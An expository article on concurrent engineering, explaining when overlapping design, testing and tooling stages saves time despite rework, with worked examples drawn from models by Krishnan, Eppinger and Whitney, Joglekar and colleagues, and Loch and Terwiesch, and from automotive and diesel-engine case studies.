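# Concurrent engineering and the rework risk of overlapping design and testing

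## How overlapping stages saves time and causes rework

In concurrent engineering, a later stage of product development begins before an earlier stage has finished. For example, toolmakers start on the presses for a car body while designers are still changing its shape, or engineers revise an engine while the previous version is still running on a test bed. The aim is to release the product earlier, but the people in the later stage work from information that may still change, and when it does, they have to redo part of their work.

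Winner, Pennell and colleagues (1988) used the term more broadly in *The Role of Concurrent Engineering in Weapons System Acquisition*, a report for the US Department of Defense, to mean designing a product together with the processes for making and supporting it. Under their definition, which Oregon State University's *Concurrent Engineering* reproduces, developers consider the product's whole life from the outset, including its disposal. A firm could meet that definition by inviting factory engineers to design meetings, without overlapping any stages. Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, use the term more narrowly to mean running interdependent development tasks in parallel. This narrower practice is the one that causes rework.

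Much of the interest in overlapping stages came from comparisons of Japanese and Western manufacturers in the 1980s. Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987), in *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, collected data on 29 development projects at 20 car companies. The average Japanese project took 42.6 months from first concept work to market introduction, compared with 61.9 months in the United States and 62.6 in Europe. It also used about a third as many engineering hours. Some of the gap arose because the Japanese projects developed simpler cars and left more of the engineering to suppliers, but after adjusting for such differences they were still about a year faster. They also overlapped their stages the most. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick ones they considered successful, so the averages reflect good practice more than typical practice. Clark and Fujimoto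 pursued the same question in *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development Explaining the Japanese Advantage*, where they treated development as a system of problem-solving cycles.

Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study by Edwin Mansfield and others of 29 innovations in chemicals, machinery and electronics, in which projects with more overlap finished faster. The managers whom Mansfield's group interviewed expected that finishing faster would take extra engineering hours, and the cost data appeared to support this.

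### The architect and the kitchen planner

An executive at the German carmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied compared designing a car to building a house. Nobody can wait until the walls are up to start planning the kitchen, but a planner who starts too early, from the architect's first floor plans, will probably have to redo the work.

The architect's work is the upstream stage, and kitchen planning is the downstream stage, which uses the architect's output. The overlap is the period when the planner has started and the architect has not yet finished. The early floor plans are preliminary information, which is upstream output shared before it is final. If the planner orders a large appliance and the architect then moves a wall, the appliance may no longer fit and the planner has to start again. This is rework, which means redoing work because the information it was based on changed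 or proved wrong.

The executive complained that his kitchen planners mistakenly took concurrent engineering to mean receiving the usual floor plans six months sooner. A wall on an early plan is only the architect's current guess, but it looks the same on paper as a wall on a finished plan. The project manager creates this uncertainty by overlapping two stages that depend on each other, even without new technology or an unpredictable market. The planner would receive final plans if the stages ran in sequence, and would not need the plans at all if the kitchen did not depend on the walls.

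A planner can avoid all rework by waiting for the final plans, but then the overlap saves no time. Partial waiting also causes delay. Terwiesch and colleagues use the term "starvation" for when a downstream team runs out of work because it has too little information to continue. Rework is often the larger worry. In the earlier studies they cite, it accounted for up to half of a firm's engineering capacity and up to a third of its development budget.

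### When overlap saves time

Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017), in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*, give the accounting for two tasks. The upstream task lasts $d_t$ and the downstream task lasts $d_d$. In sequence, the pair takes

$$d_t + d_d.$$

With overlap, the downstream task starts after an elapsed time $d_e$, which is shorter than $d_t$, and needs additional rework $d_x$. The pair then takes

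$$d_e + d_d + d_x.$$

Subtracting the second sum from the first gives a saving of $d_t - (d_e + d_x)$. Overlap therefore saves time only if

$$d_e + d_x < d_t.$$

Overlapping saves time only if the rework is shorter than the overlap, $d_t - d_e$. The length of the downstream task does not affect this condition, as long as the task keeps its team busy until the upstream task ends. Clark and colleagues had made the same point in words thirty years earlier, explaining that an earlier start brings an earlier finish unless it lengthens the task by at least as much as the overlap.

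One endurance test at a diesel-engine manufacturer runs for 57 days, repeatedly heating and cooling an engine to check the cylinder head for fatigue. Redesigning the cylinder head for the next phase takes about eight weeks. The engineers whom Tahera and colleagues interviewed would not start the redesign before day 28, because most of the fatigue appears in the second half of the test. If they started then, they expected up to 14 days of rework. Starting on day 28 instead of day 57 gives the redesign a 29-day head start, so the overlap still saves 15 days after the full 14 days of rework.

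Suppose a crack appears in the last week of the test and the redesign needs 35 days of rework (an invented figure) instead of 14. The total is then 28 + 35 = 63 days, and the project finishes six days later than it would have if the engineers had waited for the test to end.

| Case | Redesign starts after | Redesign | Rework | Finish | Against sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 57 days | 56 days | none | day 113 | |
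| Overlap, 14 days of rework | 28 days | 56 days | 14 days | day 98 | 15 days sooner |
| Overlap, 35 days of rework | 28 days | 56 days | 35 days | day 119 | 6 days later |

The break-even point is 29 days of rework, the length of the overlap. The engineers have to choose $d_e$ before they know $d_x$, so the inequality is easier to check afterwards than to use in advance. But they know that starting later tends to reduce the rework, down to zero when $d_e = d_t$. How quickly it falls depends on how early the upstream information settles (its evolution) and how much rework a given change causes downstream (the sensitivity of the downstream stage).

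Even with the overlap that saves 15 days, the team spends 70 days on a redesign that would otherwise have taken 56, a quarter more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay, which is what each extra day before release costs the developer. Clark and colleagues made a rough estimate for a very successful car that sells 200,000 units a year for five years: up to nearly $1 million in lost profit per day of delay. They discounted the postponed income at 10 percent a year, a rate they chose arbitrarily, and counted no sales lost to rivals. At anything close to that figure, two weeks of extra redesign work is cheap compared with the delay it avoids. The overlap may not be worthwhile for a product that gains little from an early release.

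The inequality also treats the two tasks as the whole project. A real project has a critical path, the chain of dependent tasks whose total length sets the finish date. Tasks outside it have slack, so they can run somewhat late without delaying the finish. Overlapping two tasks that both have slack does not make the release earlier, though it can still cause rework. If a task has two weeks of slack, a week of rework uses engineering hours but does not delay the release.

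### Two directions of overlap

Testing can sit on either side of an overlap, and the rework differs accordingly.

Overlap can put design upstream of testing, so that a test starts while the design is still changing. According to Clark and colleagues, European engineers in the car projects regarded their prototypes as perfect when testing began. Japanese prototypes were imperfect but represented the final car well enough, while American ones often did not. If the designers change the car after the test has started, the results apply to an outdated version, and the engineers may have to repeat the test. They must judge how much to repeat. At the diesel-engine company, a computer simulation was sometimes enough to check a change, but a major change required new physical tests of the whole engine. Repetition can also spread from one test to the next. In a test plan that Tahera and colleagues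 modelled, a fatigue test starts on assumed results from a vibration test. If the assumption is wrong, the fatigue test has to run again, along with every later test that relied on it.

Testing can also be the upstream stage. Further design, or production itself, then starts before the test results are in, and engineers have to change the design or the product if the results are bad. The diesel example above is one case. Another is the Japanese practice of cutting dies, the steel tools that press body panels, before the last prototype was complete. American and European firms cut theirs afterwards. A fault in that prototype could mean altering the expensive dies. Such changes cost more as a project advances. A project manager at the carmaker studied by Terwiesch and colleagues estimated that the same change cost ten times as much in each successive phase, from design through prototype tools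 to production tools.

When the overlap extends to production, finished goods can need rework. In American defence procurement, this overlap is usually called "concurrency". *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a 1988 Congressional Budget Office report, defined it as the overlap of a weapon's development with its production, and compared the degree of overlap in 14 major programmes with their cost growth and schedule changes.

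Design and testing also produce different kinds of preliminary information. A design usually narrows towards its final values, and the designers can often tell their colleagues which parts are still likely to change. Tahera and colleagues stress that a test reveals how the existing design performs, and it can reveal a flaw that nobody expected. A team that starts work halfway through an endurance test knows that the engine has not cracked yet, but this is weak evidence that it will pass if most cracks appear late.

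Teams can also skip the rework. If they change a design after testing it and don't repeat the test, they release an untested version. If they build the product before the test results arrive and don't fix it afterward, they release it with any flaws the test found. A project can run both risks at once when engineers design the next version while testing the current one, then start testing the next version before its design has settled.

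### Shorter, costlier, or only apparently shorter

Overlapping design and testing can have at least three outcomes, and the schedule alone is not always enough to tell them apart. People often speak only of whether the overlap worked or failed.

Overlap can shorten a project, as in the 98-day case, and the Japanese car projects fit this pattern. Clark and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the total duration of the engineering tasks by the engineering lead time, so a ratio above 1 means that tasks ran side by side. The Japanese projects averaged 1.63, and those with higher ratios tended to have shorter lead times (a correlation of −0.64). With only twelve projects, this correlation is suggestive at best. The Japanese teams also exchanged information more intensively, so overlap cannot explain all of the time saved.

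Overlap can also add effort without changing the finish date much, if the rework takes about as much time as the early start saved. The American projects had a ratio of 1.53, not far below the Japanese, yet across the American and European projects together Clark and colleagues found no significant relation between overlap and lead time. In the American projects, engineering changes made up 30 to 50 percent of the cost of body dies, against 10 to 20 percent in Japan. Three of the six American cars also came to market late, but that sample is too small to carry much weight. The die costs are better evidence, because they reflect the kind of rework that an early start on tooling would cause.

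The third possibility is a project that looks shorter because its flaws surface after release. The term $d_x$ in a project's records covers only the rework that engineers do before they declare the project finished. If nobody repeats the endurance test on the revised cylinder head in the 35-day case, the team makes 10 days' worth of corrections and misses the rest. The project finishes on day 94, which appears to be 19 days ahead of the sequential plan and better than the case in which overlap really did save time. The other 25 days of corrections are undiscovered rework, meaning flawed work that everyone counts as finished because no test has yet exposed it. Once the engine is on sale, the faults are escaped flaws, and the manufacturer has to deal with them in engines that customers already own.

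The car study's lead times end at market introduction, so they can easily miss such trouble. Clark and colleagues also looked at the start of production at twelve of the firms. The Japanese projects took an average of 1.4 months to return to normal quality, the American ones 11 months and the European ones 12. American cars went on sale about four months after production started. If the 11 months are also counted from the start of production, about seven months of below-normal quality came after market introduction and were left out of the lead time. These figures do not show that overlap caused the trouble, since the Japanese projects overlapped most and recovered fastest, while the European ones overlapped least and took longest.

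A firm can guard against the third outcome with a release gate, a rule that bars release until the product has passed named tests. The firm must then do the rework before release, where it shows up in the schedule, although the gate catches only flaws that those tests can find in the version being released. Tahera and colleagues note that companies may review early stages loosely, while there is still time to fix a design, and become strict at final validation. Strict reviews are hard to enforce in practice. At the diesel-engine company, the reviews between stages had prescribed dates and often took place before the tests had finished.

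## The Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney framework for deciding when to overlap

Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, based their framework for overlapping two stages on the evolution of the upstream information and the sensitivity of the downstream stage. They applied the framework to the development of electronic pagers and car doors. They argued that, without careful management, following the common advice of the time to overlap stages as much as possible could raise effort and cost and make the product worse.

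### Evolution and sensitivity

The upstream information in the framework is a design parameter, such as the depth of a plastic casing. Early in the project the designers can give only a range for it. Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2013), in *Improving overlapping between testing and design in engineering product development processes*, describe this range as an interval that starts at $\{a_{in}, b_{in}\}$ and narrows to a final value as the work proceeds. Evolution is the speed of the narrowing. If the interval at time $t$ runs from $a(t)$ to $b(t)$, a simple measure of how far the information has settled is

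$$1 - \frac{b(t) - a(t)}{b_{in} - a_{in}},$$

which is 0 at the start and 1 once the value is final. With fast evolution this number climbs early in the upstream stage. With slow evolution most of the climb comes near the end.

When an upstream value changes, the downstream team runs another iteration, which is a further pass through its work to incorporate the change. Downstream sensitivity is high if a small change requires a long iteration, and low if the team can incorporate even a large change quickly.

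In a hypothetical example of how the two properties combine, designers need 40 days to settle the depth of a casing, and a toolmaker needs 15 days to make the mould. If the toolmaker waits for the final depth, the mould is ready on day 55. The depth is initially known only to be between 20 and 30 mm, and the designers narrow that range over time. If the toolmaker starts on day 10 instead, they work to the midpoint of the range at that point and correct the mould on day 40, when the depth is final.

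If evolution is fast and the range is only 2 mm wide by day 10, the final depth can differ from the midpoint by at most 1 mm. If evolution is slow and the range is still 9 mm wide, the difference can be as much as 4.5 mm. Suppose that each millimetre costs two days of rework on a mould that is easy to alter and four days on one that is hard to alter. The latest possible finish dates are then:

| | Low sensitivity (2 days per mm) | High sensitivity (4 days per mm) |
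|---|---|---|
| Fast evolution (up to 1 mm of change) | day 42 | day 44 |
| Slow evolution (up to 4.5 mm of change) | day 49 | day 58 |

The project can finish later than under the sequential plan only when evolution is slow and sensitivity is high. At worst, the rework then takes 18 days, longer than making the original mould, because the toolmaker may have to scrap it and wait for new steel. The early start still saves time if the final depth is within 3.75 mm of the toolmaker's guess.

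### How many iterations to run, and when

In the framework, the downstream team can take in upstream changes over several iterations, before the final value is known. The manager therefore chooses how many iterations to run and when to run them, as well as whether to overlap. The goal is to minimize total lead time.

For the casing with slow evolution and a mould that is easy to alter, the toolmaker finishes the first version on day 25 and has nothing to do until day 40. If the range has narrowed to 4 mm by day 30, the toolmaker can make a correction then. The midpoint can have moved by up to 2.5 mm, so the correction takes at most five days and is finished by day 35. The final depth can now differ by no more than 2 mm, which means at most four days of rework after day 40. The latest finish is therefore day 44 instead of day 49. The toolmaker may do just as much rework as before, but some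 of it now falls in time that would otherwise have been idle.

The extra iteration can also waste time. If the midpoint moves up by 2.5 mm and the final depth then comes back down by 2 mm, the toolmaker does nine days of rework and finishes on day 44. Without the correction on day 30, the toolmaker would have made a single change of half a millimetre, done one day of rework and finished on day 41. When evolution is slow, an early update adds little information and may shift the estimate in the wrong direction, so it makes sense to delay updates until the range has narrowed further.

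### The four overlap policies

Krishnan and colleagues distinguished four ways to overlap two stages. Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann (2006), in *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities*, who adapted the framework to the design of roads, water treatment plants and building systems, summarise which one suits each combination:

| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fast evolution | Distributive overlapping | Preemptive overlapping |
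| Slow evolution | Iterative overlapping | Divisive overlapping |

In iterative overlapping, the downstream team starts from preliminary information and repeats its work as the information changes. By accepting this rework, the downstream team leaves the upstream designers their full time to look for the best value. Designers interviewed by Bogus and colleagues said that builders use preliminary information this way when they order fabricated steel.

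Preemptive overlapping removes the rework by fixing the upstream value early. If the designers freeze the casing depth on day 10, the toolmaker can finish the mould on day 25 without having to change it later. Upstream quality suffers, however, because the designers can no longer use the remaining 30 days to improve the depth. The loss is small if the depth evolves fast, since the frozen value is within 1 mm of the one they would have chosen later, but with slow evolution it could be 4.5 mm off. Bogus and colleagues therefore recommend early freezing only for information that evolves fast. They add that a frozen value sometimes proves unworkable, in which case the downstream team may still face substantial rework.

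Freezing nearly always looks like the best policy on a schedule, which shows the days saved but not any loss in the casing's quality. A manager who judges the policies by finish date alone will tend to freeze too much.

In distributive overlapping, the downstream team starts from preliminary information and the upstream designers also finalise their output early. Fast evolution keeps the loss of upstream quality small, and low sensitivity keeps the downstream rework short. Bogus and colleagues describe fast evolution with low sensitivity as the best environment for overlapping.

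Divisive overlapping is for pairs of stages where frequent updates would cause too much rework and an early freeze would reduce quality too much. The manager splits the upstream information into smaller pieces, some of which may settle early or be safe to use in preliminary form. For example, if the positions of the casing's screws settle in days while its depth stays open for weeks, the toolmaker can start on the screw holes. After the split, the manager classifies each piece again and picks a policy for it. Bogus and colleagues treat divisive overlapping as a fallback for when other strategies do not work. It usually saves only a modest amount of time because the most troublesome piece still has to wait, and some designs cannot be split because every piece depends on the others.

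Managers can also change which combination they face. Bogus and colleagues list eight strategies, drawn from their interviews and earlier research. Using standard parts, as designers of bridge girders do, makes the upstream information settle sooner. Overdesign lowers sensitivity because an engineer who specifies a generously sized storm drain does not have to redraw it when the expected flow rises a little. If the flow rises beyond the margin, the time saving is lost and the project probably costs more too. In set-based design, which Toyota used first, the teams carry several compatible designs forward and gradually drop the weaker ones. This makes the downstream team less dependent on any single upstream choice, but it adds the cost of developing designs that the firm will never build.

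### When the deadline is fixed

Krishnan and colleagues looked for the shortest lead time. Many projects, however, have a fixed launch date, so any time lost to rework lowers the product's quality. Joglekar, Yassine and colleagues (2001), including Eppinger and Whitney, modelled this case in *Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline*. They measured performance by how well the product meets its requirements, for example by a processor's clock speed or the number of bugs removed from a program.

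Their model has two coupled tasks, A and B, each of which needs information from the other. The time until the deadline $T$ has up to three parts. Task A runs alone for $S_A$, then both tasks run together, then B runs alone for $S_B$. If $S_A + S_B = T$, the tasks run in sequence, and if $S_A = S_B = 0$, they are fully concurrent. Total labour per week, $L$, is constant. While the tasks run together, a share $\varphi$ of it goes to A and the rest to B.

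Work on one task improves that task and creates rework for the other. For each point of performance that A gains, B loses a fraction $R_A$. For each point that B gains, A loses a fraction $R_B$. Both fractions are below 1, so work never lowers the combined performance. If $\alpha$ stands for the performance that a unit of labour produces, with a letter for the task and a number for the part of the project, the combined weekly gains in the three parts are

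$$r_1 = L\,\alpha_{A1}(1 - R_A)$$

$$r_2 = L\,[\varphi\,\alpha_{A2}(1 - R_A) + (1 - \varphi)\,\alpha_{B2}(1 - R_B)]$$

$$r_3 = L\,\alpha_{B3}(1 - R_B)$$

and the performance of the whole product at the deadline is

$$r_1 S_A + r_2\,(T - S_A - S_B) + r_3 S_B.$$

The manager chooses $S_A$ and $S_B$ to make this total as large as possible, without letting either task end below a minimum level. As long as that minimum does not get in the way, the choice depends on how $r_2$ compares with the other two gains:

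| Combined gain from joint work | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Higher than from either task alone | Fully concurrent |
| Lower than from either task alone | Sequential |
| Lower than from A alone, higher than from B alone | Start A first, then run both until the deadline |
| Higher than from A alone, lower than from B alone | Start both together, then finish B alone |

The rework fractions can only reduce progress. Overlap can still help because people may get more done per hour when they work alongside the other team, for instance by getting feedback sooner. The model represents this as a higher $\alpha$ during joint work.

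Suppose the deadline is ten weeks away and the whole workforce can add 10 points a week to either task. Each point gained on one task removes 0.3 points from the other, so the combined gain is 7 points a week. If the two tasks share the workforce equally and productivity does not change, the combined gain is still 7, and the product ends with 70 points whether or not the tasks overlap. If overlapping makes everyone 20 percent more productive, the total rises to 84. If it makes everyone 20 percent less productive, for example because people wait for each other's files, the total falls to 56, and the tasks should run in sequence.

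Joglekar and colleagues describe a setting less favourable to overlap than the toolmaker's. Starting early gave an idle toolmaker work to do, but they assume a fixed pool of labour that is always busy, so time spent on one task is taken from the other. They also assume perfect communication, which leaves out the effort of keeping the teams informed.

Managers will rarely know these rates. Joglekar and colleagues suggest first asking each team whether it progresses faster alone or alongside the other team. If both say alone, they recommend working in sequence. But this shortcut can give the wrong answer under their own equation. In the 84-point case, tasks A and B each advance by 10 points a week with the whole workforce and by a net 4.2 points a week during joint work, so both teams would say they progress faster alone. Yet concurrent work takes each task to 42 points, while an equal split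 in sequence leaves each at 35. Each team sees its own progress slow when it loses half the labour, but does not count what the other half achieves. In a separate discussion of the same model, Joglekar and colleagues do favour concurrent work in cases like this. It would be safer to ask the teams whether they get more done per hour of labour alone or together.

The shortcut also determined the recommendation in Joglekar and colleagues' one industrial example. A firm they call "Softex" was connecting a new web front end to its clients' older computer systems, a project with more than 25 developers. Both teams answered that joint work slowed them down, so the recommendation was to work in sequence. They answered by choosing between graphs of performance over elapsed time, a format that invites this confusion. Joglekar and colleagues describe the data as typical and plausible rather than as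 the details of the actual project, and they do not compare the result with what another schedule would have achieved. The example shows that developers can answer the survey questions, but it provides little evidence that the recommended schedule was the best one.

The minimum level also affects how the model divides time between the tasks. Suppose that A gains 20 points a week alone and B gains 10, with the same rework fraction of 0.3, and that joint work is slow enough to rule out overlap. The highest total comes from working on A for 6.25 weeks and on B for 3.75. Task A then ends with 113.75 points and B with zero, because the progress on B only offsets the rework caused by A. Since the model values a point of A and a point of B equally, the best plan does only enough of the slower task to meet the minimum and spends the remaining time on the faster one. Joglekar and colleagues set the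 minimum at zero and note that the value is arbitrary. If B were the brakes of a car, the manufacturer would have to set the minimum much higher.

### Estimating evolution and sensitivity in advance

Both models need estimates made before the project starts. Experienced people can probably make reasonable estimates for familiar work. Bogus and colleagues interviewed 16 design professionals, most with at least ten years' experience, and used their answers to list signs of how fast design information evolves and how sensitive downstream work is to changes. Information evolves slowly if the designers compare many alternatives, optimise heavily, have to satisfy many constraints or depend on outsiders such as clients and vendors. It evolves fast if the design is standardised. Downstream work is sensitive if it is close to a limit, depends on one key input, or is so integrated that a change in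 one place spreads to the rest.

These signs help a manager rank pairs of stages, but not estimate how many days of rework to expect. Records of earlier projects can help with that. Borgman and Sulonen (2003), in *A Case Study of the Impacts of Preliminary Design Data Exchange*, used project data and interviews from a network of injection-moulding companies and found that changes to the product's geometry caused 167 to 252 days of rework per tooling. Such records show a firm that its moulds are sensitive, but a firm that has never made anything similar has to guess.

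The signs that Bogus and colleagues list suggest that new kinds of product tend to evolve slowly, because they have no standard design to copy and many alternatives to try. Managers also have the least history from which to estimate how fast these products will evolve. A manager who mistakes slow evolution for fast will freeze early, and in the casing example could fix a depth that is 4.5 mm off while expecting it to be off by at most 1 mm. The designers must then either accept the worse casing or break the freeze and cause the rework it was supposed to prevent.

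The team can manage some of this risk during the project. If the range has barely narrowed by day 10, the toolmaker can wait another week. But the range is only the designers' estimate, and on unfamiliar work they may be too confident. They might report that the depth lies between 24 and 26 mm and later find that the battery needs at least 29. The range then has to widen again, and the largest change is more than half its earlier width. The calculation also fits design work better than testing.

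Even a correct estimate of evolution and sensitivity may not determine whether a company overlaps tasks. At the diesel-engine manufacturer, Tahera and colleagues found it hard to gauge how quickly uncertainty would resolve. They judged that long tests combined slow evolution with high sensitivity, the combination least suited to overlap. The company overlapped these tests with redesign anyway, because its delivery dates were fixed and its suppliers needed a design months before the tests would end.

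## Communication during overlap and what completed projects show

A downstream team cannot correct its work for an upstream change until it hears about the change. In the casing example, giving the toolmaker each new figure took no time. On a real project it does take time, because engineers have to leave their work for a meeting, or toolmakers have to take a die out of the press before they can recut it. *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998) includes this time in a model of how far two stages should overlap and how often the teams should exchange information.

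### When the teams should meet

Krishnan and colleagues treated preliminary information as a range that narrows. Loch and Terwiesch treat it as an exact value that the designers keep revising. Each revision is an engineering change, and the changes arrive at random. If the upstream stage lasts $T_1$, the average rate at time $t$ is

$$\mu(t) = \mu\left[1 + e\left(\frac{2t}{T_1} - 1\right)\right].$$

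Here $\mu$ is the average rate over the whole stage, and $e$ determines when most of the changes occur. At $e = -1$, the rate falls from $2\mu$ to zero, which corresponds to fast evolution. At $e = 1$, it rises from zero to $2\mu$, which corresponds to slow evolution. The expected number of changes is $\mu T_1$ in both cases.

A change that arrives after the downstream team has worked for a time $t$ causes $kt$ of rework, because the later it arrives, the more finished work the team has to alter. The constant $k$ measures how strongly the downstream stage depends on the upstream one. Each exchange of information also takes a fixed time $\tau$, however many changes it covers, so letting several changes accumulate first can save time.

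Suppose the teams meet whenever $n$ changes are waiting. Meetings then take up $\mu\tau/n$ of each week. Meanwhile the downstream team carries on with outdated information, and every waiting change becomes more expensive by $k$ per week. On average $(n-1)/2$ changes are waiting, so the total weekly cost is

$$\frac{\mu\tau}{n} + \frac{k(n-1)}{2}.$$

This is lowest at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau\mu}{k}},$$

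which means meeting at a rate of $\sqrt{k\mu/2\tau}$. Shops use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time, weighing delivery charges against storage. The best moment to meet is directly after a change. If nothing new has happened since the last change, the teams could have met earlier and saved some rework.

In Loch and Terwiesch's numerical example, both stages last ten weeks, one change arrives per week on average, an exchange takes three working days and $k$ is 0.09. A change that arrives halfway through the downstream stage therefore causes a little over two days of rework. At a steady rate of change, $n^*$ is 3.65, so the teams should meet after every fourth change, about once a month. If changes came four times as often, the teams should meet only twice as often and deal with twice as many changes each time.

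When the rate varies, the frequency of meetings should vary with it, so a fixed weekly meeting is unsuitable. A project with fast evolution needs most of its meetings at the start of the overlap, while one with slow evolution needs more of them towards the end.

In the model, the upstream team calls the meetings because it knows how many changes are waiting. It also tries to finish the whole project as early as possible, but real upstream teams may not, since someone else does the rework. Roels, who later modelled the timing of team meetings with Corbett, made a related point in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. People who complain about too many meetings tend to consider only their own time, but a meeting that is useless to the person sharing information may save a co-worker a week of wasted work.

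### How far to overlap

Let $\lambda$ be the share of the downstream stage that runs alongside the upstream one, and $T_2$ the length of the downstream stage. When the downstream team has worked for a time $t$, changes arrive at the rate $m(t) = \mu(T_1 - \lambda T_2 + t)$. With the best meeting schedule, the expected finish is

$$T_1 + (1-\lambda)T_2 + \int_0^{\lambda T_2} k\,t\,m(t)\,dt + \int_0^{\lambda T_2}\left[\sqrt{2k\tau\,m(t)} - \frac{k}{2}\right]dt.$$

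The first integral is the rework that would remain even if the downstream team heard of every change immediately. The second adds the time spent on meetings and the extra rework caused by hearing of changes late.

Starting the downstream stage a week earlier saves a week. But every change during the overlap then finds the downstream work a week further along and costs $k$ weeks more to absorb, and there is also an additional week of meetings and waiting changes. With a steady rate of change, these effects balance at

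$$\lambda^* = \frac{1 + k/2 - \sqrt{2k\mu\tau}}{k\mu T_2},$$

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. In the numerical example the best overlap is a little under 80 percent. Doubling the rate of changes cuts it to about 32 percent, and doubling $k$ instead cuts it to about 35 percent. At a little over ten changes a week, the stages should run in sequence. Loch and Terwiesch prove that more uncertainty, in the sense of more changes, and stronger dependence lower the best overlap in general.

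The timing of the changes has a less obvious effect. The overlaps below come from Loch and Terwiesch, and the finish times follow from their formula. All three projects would take 20 weeks without overlap.

| When changes arrive | Best overlap | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly early ($e = -1$) | 84 percent | 15.4 weeks |
| Steadily ($e = 0$) | 78 percent | 17.1 weeks |
| Mostly late ($e = 1$) | 100 percent | 18.6 weeks |

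The third project gains least from overlapping because late changes do the most damage, yet it has the largest optimal overlap. Even a short overlap exposes the downstream team to the final weeks of the upstream stage, when changes are frequent. Starting downstream work earlier adds weeks in which few changes arrive and the teams seldom need to meet. If exchanging information took no time, slower upstream evolution would always reduce the optimal overlap.

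Loch and Terwiesch warn that a firm with late changes might have to change its process in one large step, because a small increase in overlap may lengthen its projects even though full overlap would be faster. In their own example, however, a project with half the downstream stage overlapped finishes after about 18.6 or 18.7 weeks, within a day of the finish with full overlap. Moving from half to full overlap raises the time lost to rework and exchanges from about 3.7 weeks to 8.6, so a manager who cared at all about engineering hours would stop at half.

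The model does not count those hours, because its only objective is the expected finish date. It also assumes the teams keep working until the product meets a fixed quality standard. Loch and Terwiesch's simulations showed that the finish date becomes less predictable as overlap grows, which matters to a firm that would lose a lot by missing a deadline.

### Planning before the overlap

Teams can also reduce the number of changes before the work begins, for example by agreeing to use proven technology or a list of approved parts. In the model, $\alpha$ planning meetings lower the rate of change from $\mu_0$ to

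$$\mu = \mu_0 \exp(-B\alpha),$$

where $B$ measures how effective the meetings are. Each further meeting removes fewer changes than the last, so one might expect a moderate amount of planning to be best. For a steady rate of change, Loch and Terwiesch find that the firm should instead plan extensively and overlap fully, or skip the planning and run the stages in sequence. A project with very few changes to begin with can also overlap somewhat without any planning.

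The middle option is worse because planning and overlap make each other more useful. A firm that plans a little can overlap its stages a little more, but the longer overlap exposes the downstream team to changes over a longer period, and total rework may rise. Planning is worth the effort only when it makes a large overlap possible.

A problem arises if the engineering department decides how much to plan and a project manager decides how much to overlap the stages. The engineers see little reason to plan for stages that will run in sequence, and the manager sees little reason to overlap stages that nobody has planned together. Each may be choosing sensibly given what the other does, but the project takes longer than it needs to.

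### What the teams tell each other

When Loch and Terwiesch presented their research at the German carmaker with the kitchen-planner problem, the audience accepted the case for overlap and frequent communication. They had other difficulties, including with what the teams were telling each other. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore followed ten engineering decisions in the climate control system of a new car. Terwiesch spent four months on site. The researchers held about 100 interviews with 40 engineers and managers, attended the relevant meetings, and used the company's records of engineering changes and unsolved problems.

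They distinguished two properties of preliminary information. Precision is how narrowly a message fixes a value, and stability is how likely the message is to remain true. The position of a hole in the fire wall, the metal sheet between the engine and the cabin, might be given to the millimetre and still change several times. A statement that the engine will supply between 19 and 21 litres of warm water an hour is less precise but more likely to hold. Unless the sender learns more, making a message more precise makes it less stable. The engineering changes in the model revise information that was precise but unstable. A range that narrows is stable as long as it contains the final value.

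In iterative coordination, the upstream team sends its best exact estimate, and the downstream team redoes work whenever the estimate changes. In set-based coordination, the upstream team sends a range or list of possibilities broad enough to stay true, a principle Toyota also uses in its set-based design. This avoids rework, but the downstream team may have too little detail to continue, or may have to prepare for several outcomes at once.

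The carmaker used an extreme form of set-based coordination for a heat store, a device that could keep engine heat for several days and use it to warm the car at the next start. Managers wanted to see how the market responded to the device in an earlier model before deciding whether to include it, and they would not know until about a year before launch. That was too late to rearrange the engine compartment, so they told the engineers to prepare for both outcomes. Because there were only two, the engineers were able to develop an engine compartment for each in parallel, at a cost of several million euros.

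The software that controlled the fans and pumps had millions of possible settings, too many to prepare for, so the company made the settings easy to change. It separated them from the rest of the program and stored them in rewritable memory, which added about three euros to the cost of each unit. The software team could then work with exact settings and replace them late in the project, or even after the car had been sold.

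Set-based coordination failed on the air intake. The engineers at first believed they needed to know only the engine's shape, and the engine team gave them an outer boundary that its parts would stay within. This protected them only against changes in the engine's shape, and problems then came up with noise, vibration, assembly order and maintenance access. The three components the researchers tracked went through 18 formal changes, one of which cost 190,000 euros because work on the production tools had already begun.

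Terwiesch and colleagues call a situation uncertain if the engineers know which quantities matter but not their values, and ambiguous if they do not know all the quantities. Giving a range of values helps only with uncertainty. In an uncertain situation, how the teams should proceed depends on whether rework costs more than idle time or duplicate designs. In an ambiguous one, they can proceed by trial and error or wait until they understand the problem better. Loch and Terwiesch's model does not help with ambiguity either, because it requires an estimate of how many changes will come, and the engineers on the air intake would have guessed far too low.

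The company's procedures made trial and error slow. A formal change took between ten days and a year to get every signature, partly because several groups shared responsibility. In the model, by contrast, a change takes effect as soon as the teams meet. Some engineers responded to the late changes by hiring consultants to standardise the process further and curb unexpected changes. That may have made the work more orderly, but it did not settle the design of the air intake any sooner.

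The estimate that rework takes up to 50 percent of engineering capacity comes from Clark and Fujimoto and from Soderberg, not from this field study. It is an upper figure, so it does not show how much capacity a typical project uses for rework or how much of that rework comes from overlap. The field study is good evidence of how rework arises, but it covers one part of one car at one company and does not compare the project with one that ran in sequence.

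### Where overlap helped

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, Terwiesch and Loch (1999) analysed 140 completed projects from several electronics industries around the world. At the time, few studies of particular industries had confirmed statistically that overlap speeds up development. Terwiesch and Loch found that projects gained more from overlap if they resolved uncertainty early. This agrees with the model, in which overlap saves 4.6 weeks when changes come mostly early and 1.4 weeks when they come mostly late.

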